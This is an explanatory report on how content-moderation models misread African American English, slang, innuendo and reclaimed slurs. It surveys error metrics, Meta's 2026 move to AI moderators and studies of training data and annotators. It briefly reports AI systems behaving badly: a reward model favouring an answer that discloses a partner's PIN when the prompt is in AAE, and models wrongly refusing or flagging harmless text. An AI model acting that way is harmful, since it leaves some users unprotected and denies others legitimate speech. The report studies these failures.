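# Dialect and cultural bias in language models that moderate slang and song lyrics

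## How language models moderate speech and the two errors they make

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments, messages and songs break a platform's rules, and what to do with those that do. Large platforms have too much content for people to moderate alone. Users of Facebook and Instagram produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content in three months of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Automated filters have done much of the sorting for years, and companies increasingly use large language models for it. These are programs that learn from very large collections of text to process and produce language.

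Those collections contain plenty of standard English but much less of the way a particular neighbourhood or music scene talks. A model that lacks a community's knowledge may flag harmless speech because of its wording, or miss harmful speech whose wording looks fine. These two errors hurt people in different ways, and an overall accuracy figure can hide both.

### Three ways to set up an automated moderator

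A toxicity classifier is a fairly small model that scores how offensive a text is, usually between 0 and 1. Developers train it on examples that people have labelled. The platform then picks a threshold and flags any text that scores above it. Some platforms pick two thresholds. *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) describes hate-speech classifiers that sent a post to a human reviewer at a lower level of confidence and removed it automatically only at a very high one. Lowering a threshold catches more violations but also flags more harmless posts.

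A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe under a broad safety policy, normally with categories such as violence or sexual content. Developers usually make one by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on labelled examples of one task. The developer chooses the categories, so a platform with different rules must accept the mismatch or train the model again. Boicel (2024) complained in *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* that the short category descriptions in OpenAI's Moderation API, a ready-made labelling service with fixed categories, gave a company too little detail to tell whether they matched its own policy.

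The newest approach uses a general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, which is a large language model trained on broad text rather than built for one community, genre or task. The platform writes its rule in plain language, gives the model the rule and the post, and asks for a verdict. Engineers call this zero-shot use if the input includes no labelled examples. It appeals to platforms because they can change a policy by editing a paragraph, and OpenAI was already advertising GPT-4 on that basis when Boicel wrote. Most platforms use a ready-made model instead of building their own, according to *Algorithmic gatekeepers* by ECNL, a European civil-society law centre, so a flaw in one model can affect many services at once.

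Suppose someone writes "she murdered that song, somebody call the police" under a video of a singer. Software splits the comment into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. A toxicity classifier then uses those numbers to compute a score, which might be 0.72 because "murdered" often appears in violent text. If the platform removes posts that score above 0.9 and sends those between 0.6 and 0.9 to a human reviewer, the reviewer decides what happens to this comment, and the decision depends on whether they know the idiom.

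A guard model would give the same comment a label, perhaps "unsafe: violence". A general-purpose model would receive the comment, the platform's rule ("remove threats of physical harm to a real person") and, if the engineers included it, the video's caption. It would return a verdict and, if asked, a one-sentence explanation. Depending on the output, the platform's code then leaves the comment up, hides it, deletes it or passes it to a person.

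Any recent general-purpose model would probably classify this example correctly, because the idiom is common on the web. Testers can make the task harder with a contrast case, a harmless text that closely resembles a harmful one. "She murdered that song" is a contrast case for "I'll murder her if she sings that song", and a model that flags both probably relies on the wording alone.

### Speech that depends on knowing the community

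A language variety is any form of a language that a group shares, including dialects, creoles and mixed speech. African American English (AAE; some papers write AAVE or AAL) is a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak. In AAE, "he be working" means that he usually works, not that he is working right now. Singlish, Singapore's everyday English-based variety, has words and grammar from Malay, Chinese languages and Tamil. For example, "don't play play" is a warning not to fool around. Linguists call such varieties "non-standard" only because schools and publishers use another form as the standard.

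Slang is informal, often short-lived vocabulary, and it can occur in any variety of a language. In "that jacket is fire", for example, "fire" is praise. A coded term is a word or phrase whose relevant meaning is known mainly within a group. Neo-Nazis write 88 for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter, though 88 in a username is very often a birth year. Innuendo implies a sexual or hostile meaning without stating it, as when a singer offers to park his car in a woman's garage. Genre speech follows the conventions of an art form, so "I'll bury you" in a rap battle means that the speaker will deliver a better verse.

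Reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use without insult, are even harder to moderate. "Queer" is a familiar English example. The same word may be abusive when an outsider uses it, and the text alone may not show who wrote it. Boicel adds that members of a targeted group often disagree about which words they have reclaimed, so rule-writers have no settled answer to give the model.

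### Counting the errors

In an invented example, a set of 200 comments is half in variety A and half in variety B. Expert annotators, who have studied the variety they label or belong to a community that uses it, label 40 comments as breaking the platform's rule and 160 as harmless. A model then labels the same comments, and a confusion matrix compares its labels with the experts'.

| | Model flags | Model passes | Total |
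|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 26 | 14 (misses) | 40 |
| Harmless | 18 (false flags) | 142 | 160 |
| Total | 44 | 156 | 200 |

A miss is a violation that the model marks as harmless, and a false flag is a harmless text that it marks as a violation. All the usual measures come from these four inner cells:

- Miss rate, the share of violations that the model misses: 14/40 = 35%.
- Recall, the share of violations that it catches: 26/40 = 65%, or one minus the miss rate.
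- False-flag rate, the share of harmless texts that it flags: 18/160 = 11.25%.
- Specificity, the share of harmless texts that it passes: 142/160 = 88.75%.
- Precision, the share of flagged texts that are real violations: 26/44 = 59.1%.
- Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right: (26 + 142)/200 = 84%.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.591 × 0.65 / (0.591 + 0.65) = 61.9%. A harmonic mean sits nearer the lower of its two numbers, so a model cannot score well on F1 through precision or recall alone.

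Of these measures, accuracy makes a model look best when violations are rare. A model that flagged nothing would score 80 percent here, and 99 percent on a platform where one post in a hundred breaks a rule. Kayyali warns that a company boasting of a "99% accurate" classifier might mean accuracy, precision or recall.

Now split the 200 comments by variety, with 20 violations and 80 harmless comments in each half.

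| | Variety A | Variety B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught / missed | 18 / 2 | 8 / 12 |
| Harmless comments flagged / passed | 14 / 66 | 4 / 76 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 84% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 60% |
| False-flag rate | 17.5% | 5% |
| Precision | 56.3% | 66.7% |
| F1 | 69.2% | 50.0% |

Accuracy is the same for both varieties, but users' experiences of the platform differ. People who write in variety A have harmless comments removed three and a half times as often as people who write in variety B, while most of the abuse in variety B stays up. The miss rate and the false-flag rate together show this pattern. Precision and F1 don't show it, and they also disagree about which variety is better served, since precision is higher for variety B and F1 is higher for variety A.

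The error rate also depends on the denominator. The same 18 false flags are 41 percent of everything the model flagged and 9 percent of all comments. In Meta's figures for the third quarter of 2025, about one in ten removals was a mistake, but mistaken removals made up fewer than one in a thousand of all the pieces of content that people produced. The smaller figure is unlikely to reassure someone whose posts are repeatedly removed.

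### Who bears each error

A false flag mainly harms the speaker, who loses a post and sometimes an account, but readers lose the post too. If false flags repeatedly affect one language variety, its speakers may start to avoid its words in public. A miss leaves the target of the abuse, and anyone else who reads it, unprotected. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, from the international internet rights network APC, describes cases in the Global South in which online abuse that Meta failed to contain quickly turned into persecution offline.

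The same community often suffers both false flags and misses, because a model that misunderstands its language can misread both jokes and threats. The digital-rights group EFF cites internal Meta documents from around 2020, leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, which showed that software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts "77 percent of the time", while Meta's systems also failed to detect much hate speech. The denominator of the 77 percent is unclear. Read literally, it is a false-flag rate, meaning that the software deleted 77 percent of non-violent Arabic posts. More plausibly, it means that 77 percent of the deletions were wrong, a precision of 23 percent. The figure also describes software older than today's language models. In a companion article, EFF quotes the LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD as saying that automated moderation can both let harassment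 through and suppress legitimate LGBTQ posts.

Boicel found both errors in informal trials of GPT-4 that began in September 2023. A quotation from a Malcolm X speech containing the N-word triggered a content warning, but a line from a 1940s cartoon containing a slur for Chinese people did not. Boicel calls the trials unscientific, and the model is long out of date, but the trials show how a system can flag a notorious word and miss a less notorious one.

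### Meta's move from human reviewers to AI

Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta had long combined automated detection with human moderators from contractors such as Accenture. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors, switching only where the new systems consistently did better than the old methods. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. The new systems would expand coverage from about 80 languages to those spoken by 98 percent of people online, and would adapt to regional code words, emoji meanings and the slang of small subcultures.

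Meta offered little evidence for its promise about slang. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) follows the claim about slang and cultural nuance with the example of a fake sporting-goods website with suspiciously low prices. Meta's early results concerned scams, impersonation, account takeovers and sexual solicitation. The solicitation result is the most relevant, because such posts often rely on euphemism. Meta reported that its AI systems caught twice as many violations as its review teams, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes, but did not break the results down by language.

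The change then happened quickly. According to a Financial Times investigation reported in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), language models had taken over half of all human review requests by June, and Meta planned to raise that share to nine in ten for some types of content by the end of the year. Engineers had trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, which would pass on any misreadings to the models. Insiders already objected that the models were blocking or hiding harmless posts and that Meta had too few measures of their performance. Meta rejected the criticism.

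On November 25, 2026, the Guardian published further complaints from Meta employees, which Dupré (2026) summarises for the magazine Futurism in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. The employees say that the AI systems handle nuance poorly, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. They also say that some teams have shrunk to half their former size and that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected. One employee called the situation "really a mess". Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made on average 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing its rules and found 10 percent more real violations, and that users can appeal. The June coverage had included the same two percentages.

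The employees and the company could both be right. The employees are anonymous and supply no counts, and staff who handle complaints mostly see the cases that went wrong. Meta's statement doesn't include the number of mistakes humans made or the languages in the test, and an overall average doesn't show how accurate the model is for any one variety. For example, human reviewers might make 1,000 mistakes on a test, 900 on posts in widely used varieties and 100 on posts in a small one. If a model makes 720 and 150 mistakes on the same posts, its total of 870 is 13 percent lower, but mistakes on posts in the small variety have risen by half.

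Meta's regular statistics do not show error rates by dialect. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives global average precision at the end of June 2026 as around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company samples posts it has acted on and has people label them again, sometimes using two people and a third to break ties. The sample therefore excludes violations that the model missed. In the invented set above, precision was higher for variety B, even though the model missed 60 percent of violations there. If the labellers misread a dialect the way the model did, they also count a wrongful removal as correct. Meta separately estimates prevalence, roughly how much violating content people still see, but its headline prevalence figures also cover whole platforms.

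The Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, called in its *Reasonable proportionate and effective report* (2025) for fair treatment across languages and dialects in measures against online risks. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, written after the March announcement, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the possible gains but warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm and coded language. They urged Meta to publish test results showing how its models perform across different cultures. In October, the Board began its own study, using early and confidential access to Meta's system, and asked the public how companies should test and audit such models (*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, 2026).

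## Why a model misreads slang, innuendo and metaphor

Developers first train a general-purpose model to predict the next token across a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. They then adjust it using people's judgements of its answers. Toxicity classifiers and guard models also learn from labelled examples. Finally, a platform runs the finished model on a post, often with little information about who wrote it.

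Each stage can contribute to a misreading, but the evidence is much stronger for some stages than for others. In a few studies, researchers changed one thing about a model or its training and measured the effect. In most, they only counted what the data contains or measured a gap in a finished model, so any cause they propose is an inference.

### What the training text contains

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open collections of English pretraining text for AAE. They used a classifier to estimate which group's English each document most resembled, and counted a document as AAE if that was the most likely label. The share ranged from 0.007 percent of documents in RedPajama to 0.18 percent in RedPajama-v2, which is only lightly filtered. FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages used as a baseline, had an even smaller share.

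These figures may still be too high. Three AAE speakers with training in linguistics checked a sample from C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and found AAE features in only 23 to 45 percent of the documents, with the lowest share where the classifier was most confident. Many of the other documents were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne.

Filtering removes some of the little AAE in the training data. C4's developers dropped pages that contained any word on a block list of mostly sexual terms. By Deas and colleagues' counts, the list removed about 37 percent of the AAE-labelled documents but only about 8 percent of all documents. Before filtering, the grammatical feature the researchers detected most often was the missing "is" in sentences like "he running", and it was far less common afterwards. They also tested 16 newer filters, which score pages for language,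 toxicity or quality, and 13 were more likely to remove AAE than mainstream English. Most of the filters were more likely to remove hip-hop lyrics than AAE tweets.

Lyrics still make up a noticeable part of the AAE-labelled text left after filtering. About 15 percent of the AAE-labelled documents in unfiltered C4, and 12 percent in the filtered version, shared a run of eight tokens with a large database of hip-hop lyrics. These are shares of the AAE-labelled documents, although one sentence in the paper reads as if they were shares of all of C4. The 12 percent comes to roughly 34,000 of the 365 million documents in filtered C4. The true overlap could be larger because the database doesn't contain every song, but eight tokens is short enough for an ordinary phrase to match by chance.

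Of the filtered documents in which the annotators did find AAE features, they thought 51 percent were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-written, and others were companies' social media posts that used borrowed slang. A model may therefore learn AAE partly from advertising and from song lyrics that aren't labeled as lyrics.

Models may misread AAE because their training data contains so little of it, but Deas and colleagues did not train a model to test this, and they could not inspect the data behind closed models such as GPT-4o. The nearest experiment is in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), which trained models of 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by today's standards, on versions of the same text with different amounts of toxic material removed. The more toxic material was removed, the worse the models became at identifying toxic text.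 The best results came from removing the least toxic pages instead. This supports the idea that a model needs rough language in its training data to judge such language, but the experiment did not test dialects.

A later paper, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), found no such effect. When researchers raised the share of 4chan forum text in the training data from zero to a quarter, scores stayed roughly level, including on a test of toxicity detection. But the models scored only about 32 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25 percent, so they may have been too weak for a difference to show.

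Slang also changes after a model's training data is collected. *A Pretrainer's Guide* also compared models pretrained on web text from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. The models did worse when the test material came from a different year than their pretraining data, even after fine-tuning on examples from the same year as the test. The tests covered news, tweets and scientific papers, so extending the result to new slang is a modest inference.

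### Is the problem how the model splits words?

A tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, often keeps a common word whole and breaks an unusual spelling into pieces. "Building" might be one token and "buildin'" three. If this explained models' trouble with dialects, developers could fix it without retraining the model.

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested whether word-splitting causes the gap in accuracy between standard English and AAE. The study gave nine small open models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families a set of reasoning problems in matching standard English and AAE versions. Yang split both versions into single characters, so that every word was treated the same way. The gap widened for five models and narrowed for four, with no clear overall change. Word-splitting when a model reads the text is therefore not the main cause, at least for these models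 and problems.

Yang also found that AAE was harder for all nine models to predict than the standard version, by an average of 0.56 nats per token. A nat is a logarithmic unit of surprise, and a gap of 0.56 means that the models gave a typical token in the AAE version about 57 percent of the probability they gave one in the standard version (e^−0.56 ≈ 0.57). Yang trained no models and so could not say when in training this gap arises.

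### Preference training

After pretraining a general-purpose model, developers often use a reward model to score its answers. They train the reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt to give a higher score to the one people preferred. They then train the general-purpose model to produce answers that score well. A reward model that handles a dialect badly could therefore pass its mistakes on to the general-purpose model.

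Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They then used rules to rewrite the prompts and answers in African American English (AAE) grammar and spelling. All 17 models picked the preferred answer less often in AAE, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model gave a refusal the higher score in standard English, but in the AAE version, "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave the higher score to the answer that revealed the number.

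The result depends on machine-made AAE, and speakers had rated the output of the spelling rules as only moderately natural. Mire and colleagues also used 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions. On those, six reward models scored standard English higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no clear difference. This test was also imperfect because the texts lacked the prompts that reward models normally receive. Yang tested ten reward models and found that, on average, they favoured standard English for problems about algorithms and AAE for problems about logic and planning.

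Reward models are probably less reliable on African American English (AAE), but the evidence that they consistently score it lower is weak. Mire and colleagues found little AAE in the data used to train reward models. They called this a plausible, partial explanation, but didn't test it by retraining a reward model with more AAE. Applying findings about reward model scores to moderation verdicts is also an inference.

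### Models that "correct" AAE

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026) audited six finished open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters: Gemma-3, Mistral-Small-3.1, Phi-3, Phi-4, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1. The researchers took 17,479 AAE tweets, had Gemini 3 Flash translate them into standard English, and split each version into a beginning and a continuation. Even after an AAE beginning, all six models gave the standard English continuation a higher probability than the AAE one.

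In a multiple-choice version, five of the six models followed "But I ain't doing no dishes" with "I'm going to stay in my room" rather than "Imma stay in my room". The results across all the tweets were less uniform. After an AAE beginning, Phi-4 chose standard English about 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek-R1 was close to even, and Gemma-3 chose AAE 63 percent of the time. But Gemma-3 chose AAE only 43 percent of the time on a separate sample used to test remedies, so this measure may not be very stable. Some of the gap in the probability test could arise because a language model wrote the standard English versions, and machine-written text tends to be easy for other models to predict.

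The researchers also sorted the tweets by grammar. Every model's preference for standard English was strongest for sentence-level constructions, especially negative concord, in which several negative words express one negation ("ain't nobody"). Words placed before the verb, such as "done" in "she done finished", had the next strongest effect. "Finna", meaning "about to", and the habitual "be" had weaker effects in the same direction.

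The researchers tried to change this behaviour with activation steering, which alters the numbers a model computes internally as it reads (its activations). They averaged the difference between the activations for AAE and standard English over 7,000 pairs, then added that average to the activations at four of the model's layers. This raised the share of AAE continuations after AAE beginnings by 18 to 24 percentage points. LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, raised it by 6 to 12 points. Steering barely changed the choices after standard English beginnings, but the steered models still chose AAE after AAE only 50 to 66 percent of the time.

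Because the researchers intervened directly, this is good evidence that the models carry an internal signal for the dialect and that the signal affects what they write. It doesn't explain how the models acquired the preference. The audit also measured text continuation, not moderation, so it gives no false-flag rate or miss rate. Its closest result to moderation is that, depending on the model, 13 to 48 percent of posts received a different sentiment label (positive, negative or neutral) in AAE than in standard English, even after the researchers excluded posts whose label changed between two AAE versions. A model whose sentiment labels change with dialect could plausibly also differ on whether a post is abusive, but that would need to be tested.

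### When a word stands in for harm

Suppose 1,000 training posts contain a certain word and annotators have labelled 900 of them offensive. A classifier can get 90 percent of these posts right by flagging the word and ignoring everything else, which researchers call a shortcut. In a community where only one use in ten is offensive, the same rule is wrong 90 percent of the time.

Older toxicity classifiers had this problem. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) describes how words common in AAE tweets became tied to the "hate" and "offensive" labels. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) reports that even a system designed to reduce the bias flagged harmless tweets that used the N-word to mean roughly "guys", and others with an AAE construction in which "your ass" just means "you".

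Annotators' own beliefs affect what they find offensive, and they have tended to rate text with signs of African American English (AAE) as more toxic. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to detect toxicity while discouraging it from relying on those signs. The classifier wrongly flagged AAE substantially less often and remained nearly as good at detecting hate speech. The link between dialect and label was therefore at least part of the cause of the false flags.

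For guard models the evidence is weaker. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-Guard-3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard on more than 300,000 sentences from the web. They compared the verdicts with those of several filters, including the block list that had stripped so much AAE from C4. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Agreement with the block list was 0.25 for Llama-Guard and about 0.50 for the other two. This may be a sign that the guard models, like the block list, react to words without reading context. But even a perfect moderator would agree with the list to some extent, because the models' policies cover sexual content, which tends to contain sexual words.

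In a sample of 500 sentences, two linguistics students would have kept 91.3 percent of the text that guard models flagged. The researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure does not measure the guard models' usual rate of wrongful flags. The students were also deciding whether to remove a document from a collection, not whether a post broke a platform's rule.

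*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined nine models that sometimes refused to rewrite hateful text in a cleaner form. Swear words cannot explain all of the mistaken refusals, because only about 20 to 60 percent of the wrongly refused texts contained one, depending on the dataset. In the rest, the models must have been reacting to something else, such as the group that the text attacked. Judging how much swearing mattered would also require knowing how often it appeared in the texts that the models agreed to rewrite.

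### Context that the model does not receive

Some misreadings happen because the model lacks context about a post. Suppose 100 people post the same sentence containing a reclaimed slur, 70 as a joke among friends and 30 as an insult to a stranger. A model that receives only the sentence has to treat all 100 posts alike. It can flag them all and make 70 mistakes, or pass them all and make 30. More training can't reduce the mistakes below 30, but information about who is speaking to whom might.

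*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and four moderation systems on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. The human annotators came from the communities the slurs target, and their question first asked them to suppose that the post's author belonged to the targeted group. The correct answer therefore depended on the speaker as well as the wording.

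Chance and Chang also added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, which changed the models' explanations more than their verdicts. If the models had only lacked the definitions, adding them should have corrected many of the verdicts. Chance and Chang conclude that the models need judgement about context that a definition can't supply. The results fit that conclusion, but the comparison covered only prompts with and without definitions. Adding facts about the speaker would have tested it more directly.

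For lyrics, the missing context includes the genre and the rest of the song. A platform that checks each line separately ignores information it already has.

### Four misreadings

The following examples are invented, and in each of them more than one cause could be at work.

Suppose people in one city use "zup" as a verb for a sex act, and no dictionary lists it. A man writes "bet you'd zup me if I asked nice" to a colleague who has told him to stop. A model would probably fail to flag the message. The word may be newer than the training data, or so rare in it that the model never learned a meaning, and labellers who didn't know the word would have marked examples of it as harmless. A one-line definition from someone local would probably be enough here, since the rest of the message is ordinary English. If the platform's rule covers only unwanted messages, the model would also need to know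 that the colleague had objected.

In the lyric "keep the oven warm, my bread is rising", every word has its usual meaning, and the line is about sex only because the lines before it put two people in bed. A model that checks the line alone will probably miss the innuendo, and so might a careful human. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4o often misread hateful metaphors, so having the whole verse may not always be enough. The model also has to connect the image to the scene, and it helps to know that songwriters in the genre use food this way. However, a model that applies this knowledge too readily would wrongly flag a song about a bakery.

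"My roommate finna die, he ate my plate again" is a complaint about stolen leftovers. A model that knows only the literal meaning could wrongly flag it as a threat, because "die" refers to a real person and "finna" makes the death sound imminent. Training labels that tie violent words to threats would make this mistake more likely. A moderator would need to know that "plate" means a saved meal and that people exaggerate like this about small annoyances. It would also help to see whether the roommate replied with a joke and whether the writer had threatened him before.

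The comment "so brave of you to post this!" under a photo of a teenager in a new dress is praise from a close friend, but probably mockery from the tenth classmate in a row to write it. A model given only the comment will miss the bullying. Training the model to treat "brave" as a possible insult would not solve the problem, because it might then flag the friend as well. Information about who the classmates are, what they have written to the teenager before, and whether the phrase is already a running joke at school would be more useful.

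## False flags on dialects and in-group speech

Most of the evidence that moderation software is harsher on some groups' speech comes from studies that ran toxicity classifiers on tweets. Several of these studies compared the groups' average scores, or how often a classifier flagged each group's tweets. They did not check which flagged tweets were harmless, so their results only suggest a higher false-flag rate for some groups and do not measure it.

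A higher average score doesn't guarantee more flags. Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 harmless posts in variety A a score of 0.3. In variety B, it gives 90 harmless posts a score of 0.05 and another ten a score of 0.95. The average is 0.30 for variety A and 0.14 for variety B, but at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier wrongly flags ten posts in variety B and none in variety A.

A difference in flag rates does not by itself show that a classifier is biased. If it flags 20 percent of one group's posts and 10 percent of another's, it may be wrongly flagging the first group's posts, or the first group may be breaking the rules twice as often. To find out, someone has to label which posts break the rules.

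### Tweets in African American English

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train hate-speech classifiers. One held about 25,000 tweets, which its creators found by searching for terms from an online list of hate speech, and the other held about 100,000. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, had labelled both.

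Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect with a statistical model that an earlier team had built from about 60 million tweets with known locations. That team matched the locations to US census data so the model could learn which words were typical of Black, white and other neighbourhoods. In the smaller collection, a tweet's estimated probability of being AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive", where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the larger collection, the correlation with "abusive" was 0.36.

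The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets they had held back. Among tweets that the crowdworkers had not called offensive, the first classifier labelled 46.3 percent of those in AAE offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of those in white-aligned English, the wording typical of mostly white neighbourhoods. The second classifier wrongly labelled 26.0 percent of AAE tweets and 4.5 percent of white-aligned ones "abusive". It in effect had a lower threshold for AAE, since it also passed only 4.2 percent of the AAE tweets that crowdworkers had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, compared with 30.5 percent of such white-aligned tweets.

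These percentages only approximate false-flag rates, because the tweets "not called offensive" include some that the crowdworkers had called hate speech. The crowdworkers may also have marked harmless AAE tweets as offensive, as Sap and colleagues suspected, in which case the real false-flag rate would be higher.

The paper's best-known finding, that the classifiers were up to twice as likely to call AAE tweets offensive, comes from a separate collection of 56 million tweets without toxicity labels. The first classifier gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7 percent of being offensive, against 18.5 percent for white-aligned tweets. Treating this difference in average scores as bias requires assuming that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects, an assumption Sap and colleagues state in a footnote.

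*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, also from 2019, covered five datasets. The researchers trained a simple word-counting classifier on each and ran it on tweets from two groups of users, one with vocabulary strongly typical of Black neighbourhoods ("Black-aligned") and one with vocabulary strongly typical of white neighbourhoods ("white-aligned"). They made 11 comparisons, one for each negative label, such as "sexism" or "harassment". The classifiers applied the label more often to Black-aligned tweets in nine comparisons and less often in one, with no clear difference in the other. The widest gap came from a classifier that labelled 17.3 percent of Black-aligned tweets offensive, compared with 6.5 percent of white-aligned ones. Nobody had labelled the test tweets for abuse, so these rates don't show how many of the flags were wrong.

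A more recent benchmark, *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025), used a similar method to test toxic-bert, a widely used open toxicity classifier, on 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 in standard American English. The AAE tweets had an average toxicity score of 0.279, nearly 1.9 times the average of 0.148 for the standard English tweets (Ghimire reports 1.8). For "identity hate", the AAE average was almost nine times as high, although both averages were below 0.05. The median AAE tweet had a toxicity score of only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets pulled up the average.

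Ghimire also reports a higher "false positive rate" for AAE at every threshold except the extremes. Ghimire acknowledges that this is really another flag rate, because it was calculated as if all 20,000 tweets were harmless. The developers of toxic-bert now recommend a successor, which the benchmark did not include.

### Could the tweets themselves explain the gap?

All three studies used the same statistical model to decide which tweets were AAE, so they share its weaknesses. The model infers dialect from vocabulary. If swear words are more common in tweets from Black neighbourhoods, the model will rate a tweet full of swearing as more likely to be AAE, and a classifier will also rate it as more toxic. The two groups of tweets may also have been about different subjects. The gap could then come from content and profanity, with dialect playing little part. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and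 Abusive Language Detection Datasets* raises this objection to its own results and cannot rule it out.

To avoid guessing who wrote the tweets, Sap and colleagues repeated their comparison on tweets from survey participants who had reported their own race, 374 of them African American and 3,184 white. The average probability of "offensive" was about 1.5 times as high for African American authors, down from 2.1 times in the comparison by dialect. Some narrowing is to be expected, because many African Americans tweet in AAE only sometimes or never. But this check doesn't address the objection about content.

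Another response is to compare only tweets that contain the same word. The 2019 study of five collections did this for "bitch" and for the variant of the N-word that ends in "-a", which many African Americans use casually. Among tweets containing the N-word variant, the classifier with the widest overall gap labeled 57.8 percent of the Black-aligned ones and 64.5 percent of the white-aligned ones as hate speech. It labeled nearly all the rest offensive, so it flagged over 99 percent of the tweets in both groups. The results for "bitch" were similar.

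A model that flags every use of the N-word variant, whoever wrote it, would still flag Black-aligned tweets more often. The variant appeared in 2.25 percent of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15 percent of white-aligned ones, a 15-fold difference. The data doesn't show how many of these uses were harmless, so the share of flags that would be errors is unknown.

The two words explain only part of the overall gap. This classifier flagged about 22 percent of all Black-aligned tweets and 8 percent of white-aligned ones, a difference of 14 points. Together the two words appeared in at most about 4 percent of Black-aligned tweets, so they can account for at most about 4 of those points. The rest must come from other words, which could be swearing or innocent features of the dialect.

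Sap and colleagues dropped the tweets containing a given word, repeating this for every word, and almost all the correlations between AAE and the toxic labels remained. The exception was the label "hateful" in the larger collection, where the correlation fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without tweets containing the N-word variant. But removing one word at a time can't rule out the combined effect of a dozen swear words. Subject matter may also contribute. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, found that some topics in that collection were both strongly associated with AAE and more likely to be labeled abusive. People may have been more abusive when discussing those topics, or the crowdworkers may have misread their tweets.

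The objection does not apply to an experiment by Sap and colleagues that kept the tweets the same and changed only the information shown with them. Three groups of online workers rated 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweets, a second also saw each tweet's estimated dialect, and a third also saw the author's likely race. For AAE tweets, workers in the first group answered 42.5 percent of the time that the tweet could offend someone, compared with 33.1 percent in the group shown the dialect and 30.1 percent in the group shown the likely race. When asked whether they themselves were offended, workers said yes 26.9 percent of the time without the extra information and 18.0 percent when they knew the likely race. Knowing the dialect made no statistically significant difference on this second question.

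Profanity and subject matter can't explain these drops, because all three groups judged the same tweets. The actual cause is unclear. The instructions also told workers that certain words are harmless in AAE, so the experiment mixed information about the author with advice on how to answer. About three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment tested the kind of people who label training data, so it doesn't measure a classifier's error rate.

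Testers can check moderation software for dialect bias by writing the same message in two varieties of English and comparing the scores. Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 percent and its African American English (AAE) equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", 95 percent. Sap and colleagues showed only two such pairs, which illustrate the problem but do not measure how common it is. Xia and colleagues' 2020 experiment is firmer evidence because a classifier's false flags on AAE fell when they reduced its reliance on signs of the dialect.

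Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, tested language models on a much larger scale, using text that kept the same meaning across dialects. They took English statements that people had rated for toxicity and used translation software and rewriting rules to produce versions in 60 varieties from ten language groups. For one of the two Bengali varieties, a speaker from Dhaka rephrased the sentences aloud and software transcribed them. Three fairly small models, Aya-23, Phi-3 Mini and a version of Mistral NeMo, then rated each statement from 1 to 5.

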